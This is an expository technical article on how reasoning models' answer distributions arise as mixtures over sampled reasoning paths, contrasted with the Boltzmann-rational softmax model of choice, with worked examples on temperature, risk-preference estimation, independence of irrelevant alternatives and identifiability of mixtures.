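# Answer distributions of reasoning models as mixtures over sampled reasoning paths

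## How a reasoning model reaches an answer, and what the Boltzmann model of choice assumes

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of thought before it gives a final answer. Two runs of the same model on the same question can end in different answers. Inferring the model's values or abilities from those answers requires an assumption about why they differ. In a common view from economics and psychology, a chooser assigns a value to each option, and noise sometimes makes it pick a lower-valued one. The Boltzmann-rational model is the standard formula for this idea. It is almost identical to the formula a language model uses to pick its next word, so the two are easy to confuse.

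### How a language model writes

Language models generate text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step, the model processes the text so far (the user's question plus whatever the model has already written) and computes a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. As Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, the model compresses the text so far into one long vector, each token has its own vector, and the token's score is the inner product of the two. A score can be any real number.

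The softmax turns scores into probabilities: exponentiate each score, then divide by the sum. Before that step the software divides every score by a number T, the sampling temperature. The probability of token i, with score z_i, is then

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Only the gaps between scores matter, and T sets how much a gap counts. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case, a customer-support agent with a vocabulary of four tokens:

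| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At T = 1 the odds between the top two tokens are about 3.2 to 1. Changing the temperature changes these odds but never the ranking of the tokens. Halving it squares the odds, to about 10 to 1, and doubling it takes their square root, about 1.8 to 1.

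A pseudo-random draw from these probabilities then picks the token. Greedy decoding instead takes the highest-scoring token at every step. It is the limit of sampling as T goes to zero (software handles T = 0 as a special case, since the formula would divide by zero). Taking the best token each time does not guarantee the most probable text overall. Xiao and Zhu (2026) point out in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that greedy decoding can discard an opening that would have led to a better sequence.

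Extreme temperatures damage the text itself. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026) generated text from a model with 160 million parameters. They found loops of repeated sentences at low temperature and incoherent strings of words at high temperature, with a sharp transition between the two near T = 1. The model was a plain text predictor, so the transition may occur at a different temperature in today's reasoning models.

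Once the software has picked a token, it appends the token to the text and the model computes a new set of scores. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of each token's probability given the text before it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of only twenty tokens. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, one different draw can change everything that follows. In the support example, a run that draws "escalate the case" where another drew "look up the order" goes on to do different things for the same customer.

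With fixed weights, input and numerical conditions, computing the scores is deterministic, and randomness enters when the software draws the token. In commercial services, as Hydari and Iqbal also describe, a server processes each user's request in a batch with other people's, and the make-up of that batch can shift the scores very slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one scores higher, so even greedy decoding may give different answers on different days.

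Training fits these probabilities to text, and nothing in the training objective refers to the world. A high probability therefore means that a text is typical, and, as Aboulalaâ stresses, a typical text may be false.

### What the chain of thought changes

In the economics paper *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had language models play a simple two-option game with and without reasoning. With reasoning off, the model had to reply with only a single letter, which took one draw from one set of scores. With reasoning on, Foster instructed it to think step by step and finish with the sentence "Therefore, I choose X", so it wrote many tokens before the letter.

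By the time the model scores the options for the final letter, its reasoning is part of the input, so a different chain of thought would have produced different scores. The full chain of thought from one run is called a reasoning path, or trace. The model writes it token by token, like any other text. Ordinary sampling, repeated over a long chain, may fully explain why traces vary. Hydari and Iqbal warn that this variation does not imply that the network contains a hidden mechanism for picking a line of argument at random. A company can add search or voting, but these run outside the model.

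If we ask a reasoning model the same question 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation, it might give answer A 60 times and answer B 40 times. These counts estimate the model's answer distribution, which is the probability of each final answer to a fixed prompt. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) expresses the probability of an answer as a sum over all the token sequences that end in it.

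The estimate is fairly rough. With 100 runs, a share of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Foster collected 480 replies per decision problem from models on local hardware, which gives a margin of about 4.5 points around an even split, but only 120 from commercial models, where every call costs money, which gives a margin of about nine points. Foster spread each set of replies over twelve versions of the prompt that varied the letters and order of the options, because language models tend to favour particular letters and list positions. An answer distribution describes the replies to one exact prompt, so pooling several versions adds the differences between prompts to the differences between runs.

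The tally also leaves out the reasoning traces. A researcher who runs a model on local hardware can read them. The companies behind the commercial models in Foster's study return only summaries of the reasoning, so an outside researcher often has little more than the final answers.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

The Boltzmann-rational model makes the probability of choosing option a proportional to the exponential of its value:

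P(a) ∝ exp(beta × U(a))

Here U(a) is the value, or utility, of the option, and beta is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the chooser picks higher-valued options. With two options, A and B, the formula reduces to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (U(A) − U(B))))

If A is worth 1 more than B, the chooser picks A 73% of the time at beta = 1, 88% at beta = 2, and more than 99% at beta = 5. At beta = 0 it picks each option half the time, whatever their values. Reverdy and Leonard (2015) use the two-option formula as their opening example in *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions*, a paper on how to fit such models.

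This is also a softmax, with beta in place of 1/T, so some authors call beta the inverse temperature. (Xiao and Zhu write β for the sampling temperature itself, so a high β means more randomness in their book and less in the choice literature.) But sampling temperature divides the scores of tokens at every step of a text that may run to thousands of steps, whereas beta multiplies the values of whole options, once per choice.

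The Boltzmann model assumes that each option has one value, that this value stays the same from one choice to the next, and that a single number describes all the noise. It also implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the odds between two options do not change when a third is added. Suppose an option C, worth exactly as much as B, is added to the example at beta = 1. The share of A falls from 73% to 58% and that of B from 27% to 21%, but A remains 2.7 times as likely as B because the odds depend only on the gap in value between A and B.

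The Boltzmann model is named after the Boltzmann distribution in statistical mechanics. The property about the third option links the model to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, whose choice axiom it satisfies, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. The economist Daniel McFadden made the model a practical tool. In an account for Access Magazine, McFadden recalls building on the work of Luce, Thurstone and Marschak to forecast how people would travel to work. His team tested the approach on BART, a rail system then under construction around San Francisco. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team predicted 6.3%, and the figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden concedes that they were partly right for the wrong reasons, because they had overestimated how far people would walk to a station. He received half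 of the 2000 economics prize for this line of work, according to the Nobel Prize website's page *Daniel L. McFadden*.

McFadden started from a population with different tastes, in which self-interest leads some people to take the train and others to drive. Each traveller may be certain of their choice, in which case the probabilities describe the mix of people. The same formula can also describe one person who wavers between the two.

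Computer scientists adopted the formula for inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring what rewards an agent is after from its actions. The version that *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces to Ramachandran and Amir applies the formula to each action, whose value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally from then on. Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential to whole sequences of actions instead. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) extended the idea to behavior such as switching off a robot, which they treat as a choice between "off" and "do nothing". The robot can use that choice to update its estimate of what the person wants. They also justify the exponential form. If we assume only that a chooser's picks come, on average, within some small distance of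 the best available reward, the least committal distribution over its choices is the Boltzmann one. A chooser whose picks fall further short on average gets a lower beta.

The same model of choice underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that developers usually hold beta fixed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that framing effects, loss aversion and anchoring push people's choices in particular directions, while the model treats errors only as noise around a maximum. No setting of beta reproduces these biases.

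### Working back from choices to values

In all these uses, researchers apply the formula in reverse, to infer values from observed choices. They try different parameter settings and keep the one with the highest likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the observed choices under that setting. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation.

If we treat the runs that gave 60 answers of A and 40 of B as independent and fix beta at 1, the formula gives each run a 50% chance of ending in A when A and B have equal value, and a 73% chance when A's value is higher by 1. The likelihood peaks at a gap of 0.405, the natural logarithm of 60/40, where the formula gives exactly 60%. The observed answers are about 7.5 times as probable at that gap as at a gap of zero, and about 56 times as probable as at a gap of 1. We would therefore estimate that the model values A slightly more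 than B.

That number depends on the choice of beta. Setting beta to 2 halves the estimated gap, to 0.203, and fits the answers equally well, because only the product of beta and the gap enters the formula. To compare values across questions, a researcher has to assume that beta is the same for all of them.

The Rasch model, used in educational testing to estimate ability, has the same form but replaces the value gap with the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. On this scale, the ability of a reasoning model that gets a question right 88% of the time is twice as far above the question's difficulty as that of one that gets it right 73% of the time.

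Researchers already apply this approach to language models. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with stated returns and risks, and estimated that all twelve are risk averse. They asked for one-token answers, for which the softmax over scores is formally a McFadden random utility model. Where a company keeps the scores secret, they sampled the same choice repeatedly and used maximum likelihood, as they would with human subjects. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) fits a Boltzmann formula to a language model agent's actions and interprets the result as the value the agent places on each situation. It fits the formula twice, once with the model's internal activity from before the reasoning and once with the activity from after it.

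The accuracy of such an estimate depends on how well it describes the noise, and for a reasoning model at least two explanations would produce the same 60–40 split. The model may rate A slightly above B, with random noise in those values that differs from run to run and sometimes reverses their order. Or the chains of thought may have taken different approaches. Perhaps 60 of them took one that almost always leads to A and 40 took one that almost always leads to B, so that each run's answer was nearly certain by the time the run reached it.

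## One-token answers, where the softmax model of choice holds exactly

If the model behind the 60–40 split had to reply with a single token, A or B, there would be no chain of thought to vary between runs, and each run would draw one token from the same scores. The Boltzmann model would then be right by construction, with the token scores as the values of the options and 1/T as beta.

### Sampling as picking the largest noisy score

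Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling a token from the softmax is equivalent to adding random noise to every score and picking the token with the largest total,

U_i = u_i + T × e_i

where u_i is the score of token i and T is the sampling temperature. Each e_i is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a draw falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

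The proof converts each noisy total U_i into a waiting time, t_i = exp(−U_i / T), so the largest total gives the shortest wait. If e is a Gumbel draw, exp(−e) has the same distribution as the waiting time for a random event that happens once per unit of time on average. The event for token i therefore happens at an average rate of exp(u_i / T). When several independent events of this kind are pending, the probability that a particular one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) derives the same result from the fact that the largest noisy total also follows a Gumbel distribution, whichever token it belongs to.

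Software can sample a token directly from the probabilities, without generating Gumbel noise. A given token has the same probability under both methods, so no one could tell from a record of answers which was used.

A researcher who applies McFadden's model to commuters sees only their choices and has to assume that the noise is Gumbel. With an open language model, the researcher can read the scores directly and knows the noise distribution from the sampling rule.

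Temperature is then the scale of the noise. For two tokens, the logarithm of the odds is

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = (u_A − u_B) / T

The log-odds plotted against 1/T form a straight line through the origin, with a slope equal to the difference between the two answers' scores. The answer frequencies at one temperature therefore determine those at every other temperature. A model that answers A 80% of the time at T = 1 must answer A 94% of the time at T = 0.5 and 67% of the time at T = 2. Since temperature never changes the ranking, the greedy answer is also the most frequent one.

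These predictions require each answer to correspond to exactly one token, which is often not quite true. The vocabulary of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has seven tokens that read as the letter A, including versions in lower case or with a space in front. Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of all the tokens for each letter. Suppose two such tokens for A have probability 30% each and the only token for B has 40%. Sampling at T = 1 returns A 60% of the time, but greedy decoding returns B. At T = 0.25, sampling returns B 61% of the time. The softmax still holds for individual tokens, but not for the answers once an answer's probability is a sum over several tokens.

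Sampling settings can also break the result. Many services use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before the draw. This sets their probability to zero, which a softmax over finite scores never does, so Buchanan and Foster switched off top-p sampling.

### Estimating risk attitudes

The study covered seven open models, whose scores anyone can read, and five closed ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation (the usual measure of risk), asked which one the model preferred, and ended with the words "I choose Option". Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%.

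To turn scores into risk attitudes, they assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ has the value

V = μ − r × (σ² + μ²)

where a positive r means risk aversion and r = 0 means caring only about expected return. (In the paper r is called β, but it has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.) They also assumed that a token's score is κ times the value of its portfolio, plus a constant that is the same for every token in the prompt. A portfolio's probability is then proportional to exp(κV / T), so κ/T is the rationality parameter.

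The open models required no sampling, because one pass through the model gives the exact scores for A and B. Regressing the score gap on the differences in μ and in σ² + μ² gives κ and r. To remove any fixed bonus for the first position, they presented each of the 680 pairs in both orders and took half the difference between the two score gaps.

For the closed models, they estimated the same parameters from 20 replies to each of 400 pairs in both orders. Such choices reveal only the ratio κ/T, so sampling at other temperatures would add no information about r. The scores behind these choices may also shift slightly between requests, and Hydari and Iqbal note that a fixed random seed usually cannot prevent this.

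The estimates of r ranged from about 0.003 for the two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. A portfolio that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30% has a higher value than one that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10% if r is below 0.0057. By these estimates, eight of the models would choose the riskier portfolio more often than not, and the other four would favour the safer one.

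The estimates of κ varied far more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B. In the same example, Qwen 3 8B would pick the riskier portfolio about 67% of the time and Gemma 4 about 84%, even though Gemma 4 is more risk averse. Gemma 4's κ is almost five times as large as Qwen 3 8B's, so a smaller difference in value produces a larger gap in scores.

Buchanan and Foster also checked the method on known values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if r were 0.0001 and another as if r were 0.0045. On pairs not in the training data, they recovered 0.000087 and 0.00456.

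### Whether stable values lie behind the scores

The Gumbel result is an identity that holds for any scores, so it gives no evidence that a model has values. The study uses six consistency tests, each with a perfect score of 1, to check whether the scores reflect values that stay the same from one prompt to the next.

| Test | What it requires | Range over twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability goes to the labels on offer | 0.758–1.000 |
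| Monotonicity | A portfolio with higher return and lower risk is the more probable choice | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Gradual change from a worse portfolio to a better one passes through indifference | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | A model that favours A over B and B over C also favours A over C | 0.857–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.000–0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | The odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third, worse than both, joins the list | 0.122–0.920 |

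The models did well when the content of the options determined the answer. Even on transitivity, only Claude 4.5 Haiku scored below 0.95. But on reflexivity, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. Given two identical portfolios, these models put nearly all the probability on one label.

This bias is harmless when the two portfolios are identical, as Buchanan and Foster point out, but it also affects choices between different portfolios. They counted how often the open models picked the same position after the two portfolios swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened 14% of the time when higher return came with higher risk, and 42% of the time when the two portfolios had equal estimated value.

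Softmax guarantees IIA within a single prompt. The odds between A and B depend only on their two scores, so blocking every other token would leave those odds unchanged. But adding an option to the list changes the prompt, and the model then computes new scores for A and B. IIA across prompts requires the gap between their scores to stay the same, which softmax does not ensure.

An IIA score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds. Gemma 4 had the lowest score, 0.122, which means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, 0.920, a factor of about 1.2. Gemma 4 also has the largest κ and Llama 3.1 8B the smallest, which is probably no coincidence. The score measures changes in log-odds, so the same instability in value lowers the score more when κ is large. When Buchanan and Foster trained three otherwise identical models with κ set to 1, 2 and 4, the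 IIA score fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then to 0.496. A model's rank on this test is therefore a poor guide to how stable its values are.

They suggest that position bias and IIA failures are closely related. Their own figures support this only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.24 between the two scores across the twelve models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored zero on reflexivity and 0.802 on IIA, while Gemma 2 9B scored 0.797 on reflexivity and 0.327 on IIA.

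Other researchers have found IIA failures in quite different tasks. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from survey questions, where a model might put 84% on family being "very important" and 7% on "not very important". Removing the option "not at all important", which had almost no probability, might change these figures to 75% and 15%, lowering the odds from 12:1 to 5:1.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested whether the option list is the cause. They had models assign customer messages and news stories to categories, and measured the odds of the right answer against its strongest rival. For a small Qwen model that saw all the options in its prompt, adding one option typically changed these odds by a factor of two to three. For a model that scored each option separately, the odds barely changed. Neither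 system's results varied between runs, so run-to-run variation cannot explain the difference. Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option, fell in between.

Failing IIA is not always a mistake, as the classic example of the red bus and the blue bus shows. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to drive or to take a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. IIA implies that each option now gets a third, so the share of the car falls from a half to a third because of a coat of paint. Rajput and colleagues created the equivalent situation by adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer to the list. The right answer's share in Jev fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, where IIA predicts about 49%. Jev's violation was the sensible response. The violations in the portfolio study are harder to defend, since the third portfolio was worse than both of the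 others. (People fail this kind of test too.)

In at least some of these models, the amount of risk aversion also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a terse, table-like format, the estimated r for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, about a sixtieth. For Ministral 3 8B it fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, and for Gemma 4 it hardly changed. Every estimate was still positive, so the finding of risk aversion holds.

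### When text comes before the answer

Buchanan and Foster say they measure the preference a model has before it reasons. In Helzner's (2026) *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead wrote a short assessment of each of several gambles before choosing among them, with the same temperature for both stages. Helzner fitted a softmax model to the choices, with a sensitivity parameter equivalent to beta.

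If sensitivity were proportional to 1/T, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 would cut it to a fifth. For GPT-4o it fell only by about half, from 107 to 52. Claude showed no clear trend, though the data were too noisy to rule one out. The written assessments may not fully explain this. At T = 0, there is no sampling noise and the formula predicts infinite sensitivity, but the estimate for GPT-4o was only 110. Some of the apparent noise must therefore come from something other than sampling, such as choices that the assumed values do not explain.

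A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* describes temperature sampling as a fresh random perturbation at every step, so the Gumbel result applies separately to each of those tokens and, given the chain of thought before it, to the final letter. But the scores for A and B depend on that sampled chain, so the formula can't use a single score gap across runs.

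## The answer distribution as a sum over reasoning paths

Since the scores for the final answer depend on the chain of thought, the probability of an answer is an average over all the chains the model might have written. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, express it as

m(a|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) × p(a|x, z)

where x is the prompt, z is a reasoning path and a is a final answer. The sum runs over every path the model could write, and m(a|x) is the answer distribution.

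### The parts of the formula

The factor p(z|x) is the probability that the model generates path z given the prompt x. It is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the path, up to the marker that ends the reasoning. A path of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 2 × 10^-46, so a researcher will almost never sample the same long path twice.

The factor p(a|x, z) is the probability of answer a once the path is complete. If the answer is a single token, this is the softmax from the previous section, applied to scores that depend on both the prompt and the path. The probability is often close to 0 or 1, because many paths come close to stating the answer before they end. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about a woman who sells eggs. The path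 includes the calculation "9 eggs * $2 = $18", and the final sentence only has to repeat the 18.

Wang and colleagues treat the path as a latent variable, an intermediate quantity that leads to the answer and that they sum over. A latent path can still be read, but a single run shows only one of the many paths that contribute to the sum.

Arzhantsev and colleagues point out that the boundary between path and answer is a convention, since the model only assigns probabilities to whole texts. They place the boundary at the marker that ends the reasoning. Moving it to just before "= $18" would make the answer depend more on the second factor, but would not change m(a|x).

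The researcher also has to decide what counts as an answer. Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) converts every reply to a label, including one for replies with no usable answer. Programs and proofs are harder, because two programs with different text may do the same thing, and m(a|x) depends on whether the researcher counts them as one answer or two.

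The answer distribution differs from the probabilities a model gives when it skips the reasoning. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses separate symbols for the two. For example, a model could reply "18" nine times out of ten when it has to answer at once, but four times out of ten when it reasons first.

### An example with three routes

Suppose a question has two plausible answers, 12 and 18, and that the model's reasoning paths fall into three groups, or routes, each with its own approach to the problem. A route's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its paths. Its chance of ending in 12 is the average over those paths, weighted by how likely each one is. The formula then has three terms instead of an astronomical number:

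| Route | Probability of route | Chance of ending in 12 | Chance of ending in 18 | Contribution to m(12) | Contribution to m(18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.392 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.343 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.596 | 0.404 |

The model answers 12 about 60% of the time, even though its most likely route almost always leads to 18. Routes 2 and 3 are each less likely than route 1, but both lead to 12, and together they account for 60% of runs.

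A researcher who fits the Boltzmann model to these frequencies, with beta set to 1, would conclude that 12 is worth 0.389 more than 18 (the natural logarithm of 0.596/0.404). No single run shows the preference this estimate describes, which is slight and often overridden by noise. Once the model has taken a route, the log-odds between the two answers are 3.89 in one direction or the other, ten times the estimated gap.

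The 0.389 also differs from the average of the gaps on the three routes, which is 0.78 when weighted by the routes' probabilities and would put the share of 12 at 69%. The two differ because the formula averages probabilities, and an average of several softmaxes is generally not the softmax of the average scores.

Discarding replies that contain no answer can also change the measured distribution. In the same example, suppose route 3 takes longer and half of its runs hit the length limit before they finish. If the researcher discards those runs, the answer 12 makes up 54% of the rest, although the model reasons in the same way as before.

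### Estimating the distribution from repeated runs

Zhou and colleagues call the sum intractable, since there are far too many possible paths to add up. In practice, one can estimate it by running the model n times on the same prompt and counting the answers. Each run draws a path with probability p(z|x) and then an answer with probability p(a|x, z), so the share of runs that end in a is an unbiased estimate of m(a|x). Each run should count equally, because likely paths already turn up more often and weighting runs by the probability of their paths would count that probability twice.

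Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for scores of this yes-or-no kind:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed share. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. For a share of 59.6%, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points with 100 runs and 12.3 points with 16, the number of continuations that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sample at each point in a path. A margin of one point either side would take about 9,250 runs.

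The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which is why Foster began each one in a fresh conversation. It also works poorly when n is small or the share is near 0 or 1. If all 16 runs end in 12, the standard error is zero, which would imply that the model always answers 12. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals based on this kind of standard error on simulated data. Even with 100 observations, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is 81% to 100% when all 16 runs agree, or a Bayesian interval, which gives almost the same range.

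When the answer is a single token, Miller advises reading its probability directly from the model, which removes the sampling error. With a chain of thought, this works only for the second factor. A researcher can sample 100 paths and record p(a|x, z) at the end of each one instead of drawing an answer. Zhou and colleagues show that this reading is exact when the answer can be written in only one way. When it can be written in many ways, they prefer to draw several answers from the same path and count the correct ones. In the three-route example, reading the probability reduces the standard error only from 4.9 to 4.7 points, because nearly all the uncertainty is about which route the model takes.

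Often the aim is only to find the most likely answer. *Refining Answer Distributions for Improved Large Language Model Reasoning* (Pal, Chételat and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as repeated sampling to find the peak of an underlying distribution. This takes fewer runs than estimating every answer's share, but when the top shares are close, a less likely answer can still come out ahead. With 40 runs per question, the number Wang and colleagues used, the three-route model would give a majority for 18 about 8% of the time and a tie about 6% of the time.

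### Why counts for one prompt cannot settle the matter

One could object that the formula explains nothing, since any distribution can be described as a mixture. For example, if a model answers 12 with probability 0.596 and 18 otherwise on every run, its answers could equally be described as a mixture of two kinds of run, one that always gives 12 and one that always gives 18.

The same is true of the softmax. For any distribution that gives every answer a nonzero probability, we can set each answer's value to the logarithm of its probability. At beta = 1, the softmax then returns the same distribution, because exponentiating undoes the logarithm and the probabilities already add up to 1.

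Sampling more answers to the same prompt does not help distinguish three routes from one pair of noisy values. In both cases, the answers are independent draws from the same distribution, m(a|x). The probability of getting 12 in 60 of 100 runs, in any given order, is 0.596^60 × 0.404^40 under either explanation. The two likelihoods are equal for any number of runs.

Economists have met this problem with quantal response equilibrium, a popular theory of games in which players choose noisily but favour options with higher payoffs. Experimenters had taken the theory's close fit to their data as strong support. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, unless one restricts the noise, the theory can fit any behaviour in any single game, "no matter the number of replications".

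Their proof is easy to apply to the example. Suppose the model values 18 at 1 more than 12, and noise affects only the value of 12. The noise is +1.5 with probability 0.596 and −2.21 otherwise, which averages to zero. The noisy value of 12 is then higher than the value of 18 in 59.6% of runs. So the same counts fit both a model that prefers 12 and a model that prefers 18. The Boltzmann model rules out a preference for 18 only by assuming Gumbel noise.

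Haile and colleagues also cite a converse result by the economist Steven Berry. If we fix the noise distribution and leave the values free, we can reproduce any choice frequencies by choosing suitable values. A researcher who infers a language model's values from its answers to one prompt is in this situation. If the values are known in advance, as with cash prizes, the Boltzmann model is testable, but with two options the test is weak, because we can find a beta to fit any result in which the better option is chosen at least half the time.

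Simplicity may not decide between the accounts, even though with two answers the softmax needs only one number, the gap in value, and the three-route mixture needs five. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who sees everything a person does and tries to separate the person's goals from how the person pursues them. Any goals fit any behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person plans. They argue that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person has no goals and just acts that way. Another explanation, about as simple as the sensible one, reverses both the goals and the planning, so that the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

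Their result concerns what an agent wants, which is harder to establish than how its answers vary. Researchers can study this variation in a language model in ways they can't with a person. For example, they can return the model to the same point in its reasoning as often as they like.

### Observations that can separate the accounts

To make predictions, each account has to commit itself to something beyond the counts. Suppose the softmax account holds that each answer has a fixed value, with a gap of 0.389 in favour of 12, and that one level of noise does the rest. The path account holds that the three routes are real. Both put the share of 12 at 59.6%, but they disagree about what happens next:

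| Observation | Softmax over answers | Sum over three routes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the path fixed and draw two answers from it | The two agree 52% of the time | The two agree 96% of the time |
| Compare the greedy answer with the majority vote | Both are 12 | The vote gives 12; greedy decoding gives 18 if it follows route 1 |
| Change the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | The share of 12 rises to 69% | The share of 12 falls to 54% |
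| Change the options: add a third answer that attracts route 3 | The odds of 12 against 18 stay at 1.48 | The odds fall to 0.87 |
| Change the stakes: multiply them by ten | The share of 12 rises to 98% | The share of 12 stays at about 60% |

A researcher can hold the path fixed by saving a finished path, giving it back to the model and drawing several final answers from it. Ordinary runs provide only one answer per path, the case that *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020) describes as a typical mixture model with no grouping in the data. Groups of answers from the same path contain more information. In *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) prove that 2k − 1 observations per group are always enough to identify a mixture of k components, and that fewer sometimes are not.

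In the example, routes 2 and 3 have the same answer probabilities, so there are only two components, and three answers per path are enough to find them. If all three routes had different probabilities, it could take five. Two answers per path are enough to reject the hypothesis that every path has the same answer probabilities. With an open model, the researcher can read the probabilities from the scores instead of estimating them from counts. Outside researchers can't run the test on most commercial models, which return only summaries of the reasoning.

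Holding the path fixed can rule out noise at the final step, but not a softmax account in which the noise enters earlier. The model might form a noisy value for each answer while it reasons, and the last token might only give the answer with the highest value. That version also predicts that answers from the same path will nearly always agree, so the other observations are needed to test whether the noise during the reasoning behaves like a softmax.

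**The greedy answer can differ from the majority vote.** When a model samples its answer directly from a softmax over answers, as with one-token answers, the greedy answer is also the most frequent one. In a reasoning model, greedy decoding follows a single path to its end. If that path belongs to route 1, the greedy answer is 18, while most sampled answers are 12.

Agreement between the two would not refute the path account, since greedy decoding picks one token at a time and may not follow the most likely path. Disagreement counts against the softmax account only if there are enough runs to be sure which answer is most common. The researcher must also rule out the simpler cause from the previous section, where several tokens stand for the same answer and split its probability.

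**Changing the temperature.** If sampling temperature acts as the noise in the values, the softmax account predicts that halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. On the path account, temperature affects every token in the reasoning path. The 54% in the table assumes that the model chooses its route in one draw and its answer in another. Under that assumption, halving the temperature makes both route 1 and the answer 18 more likely. Real routes take shape over many tokens, so the path account does not predict the size of the change, or even its direction.

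In a weaker version of the softmax account, beta falls by some unknown amount as the sampling temperature rises. The 69% no longer follows, but 12's lead must still shrink as the temperature rises. 12 must also stay ahead at every temperature, so a change in the leading answer would contradict both versions.

The softmax account implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the odds between 12 and 18 cannot depend on which other answers are available. On the path account, adding an option can change those odds. For example, if the question becomes multiple choice and includes 15, and route 3 now leads to 15 wherever it used to lead to 12, the share of 12 drops to 35% while that of 18 stays at 40%, so 18 becomes the most frequent answer.

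The one-token experiments showed that adding an option also changes the prompt, which can shift the scores even without reasoning. A change in the odds is therefore evidence against fixed values, but not by itself evidence for reasoning paths. Haile and colleagues describe a weaker test that covers a much larger family of models, in which the values are random but their distribution stays the same when the options change. In these models, removing an option never makes any remaining option less likely. The path account also passes this test if, as in the example, the paths keep their probabilities and only gain or lose a possible final answer. A failure would mean that the list of options affects which paths the model takes or what it concludes from them.

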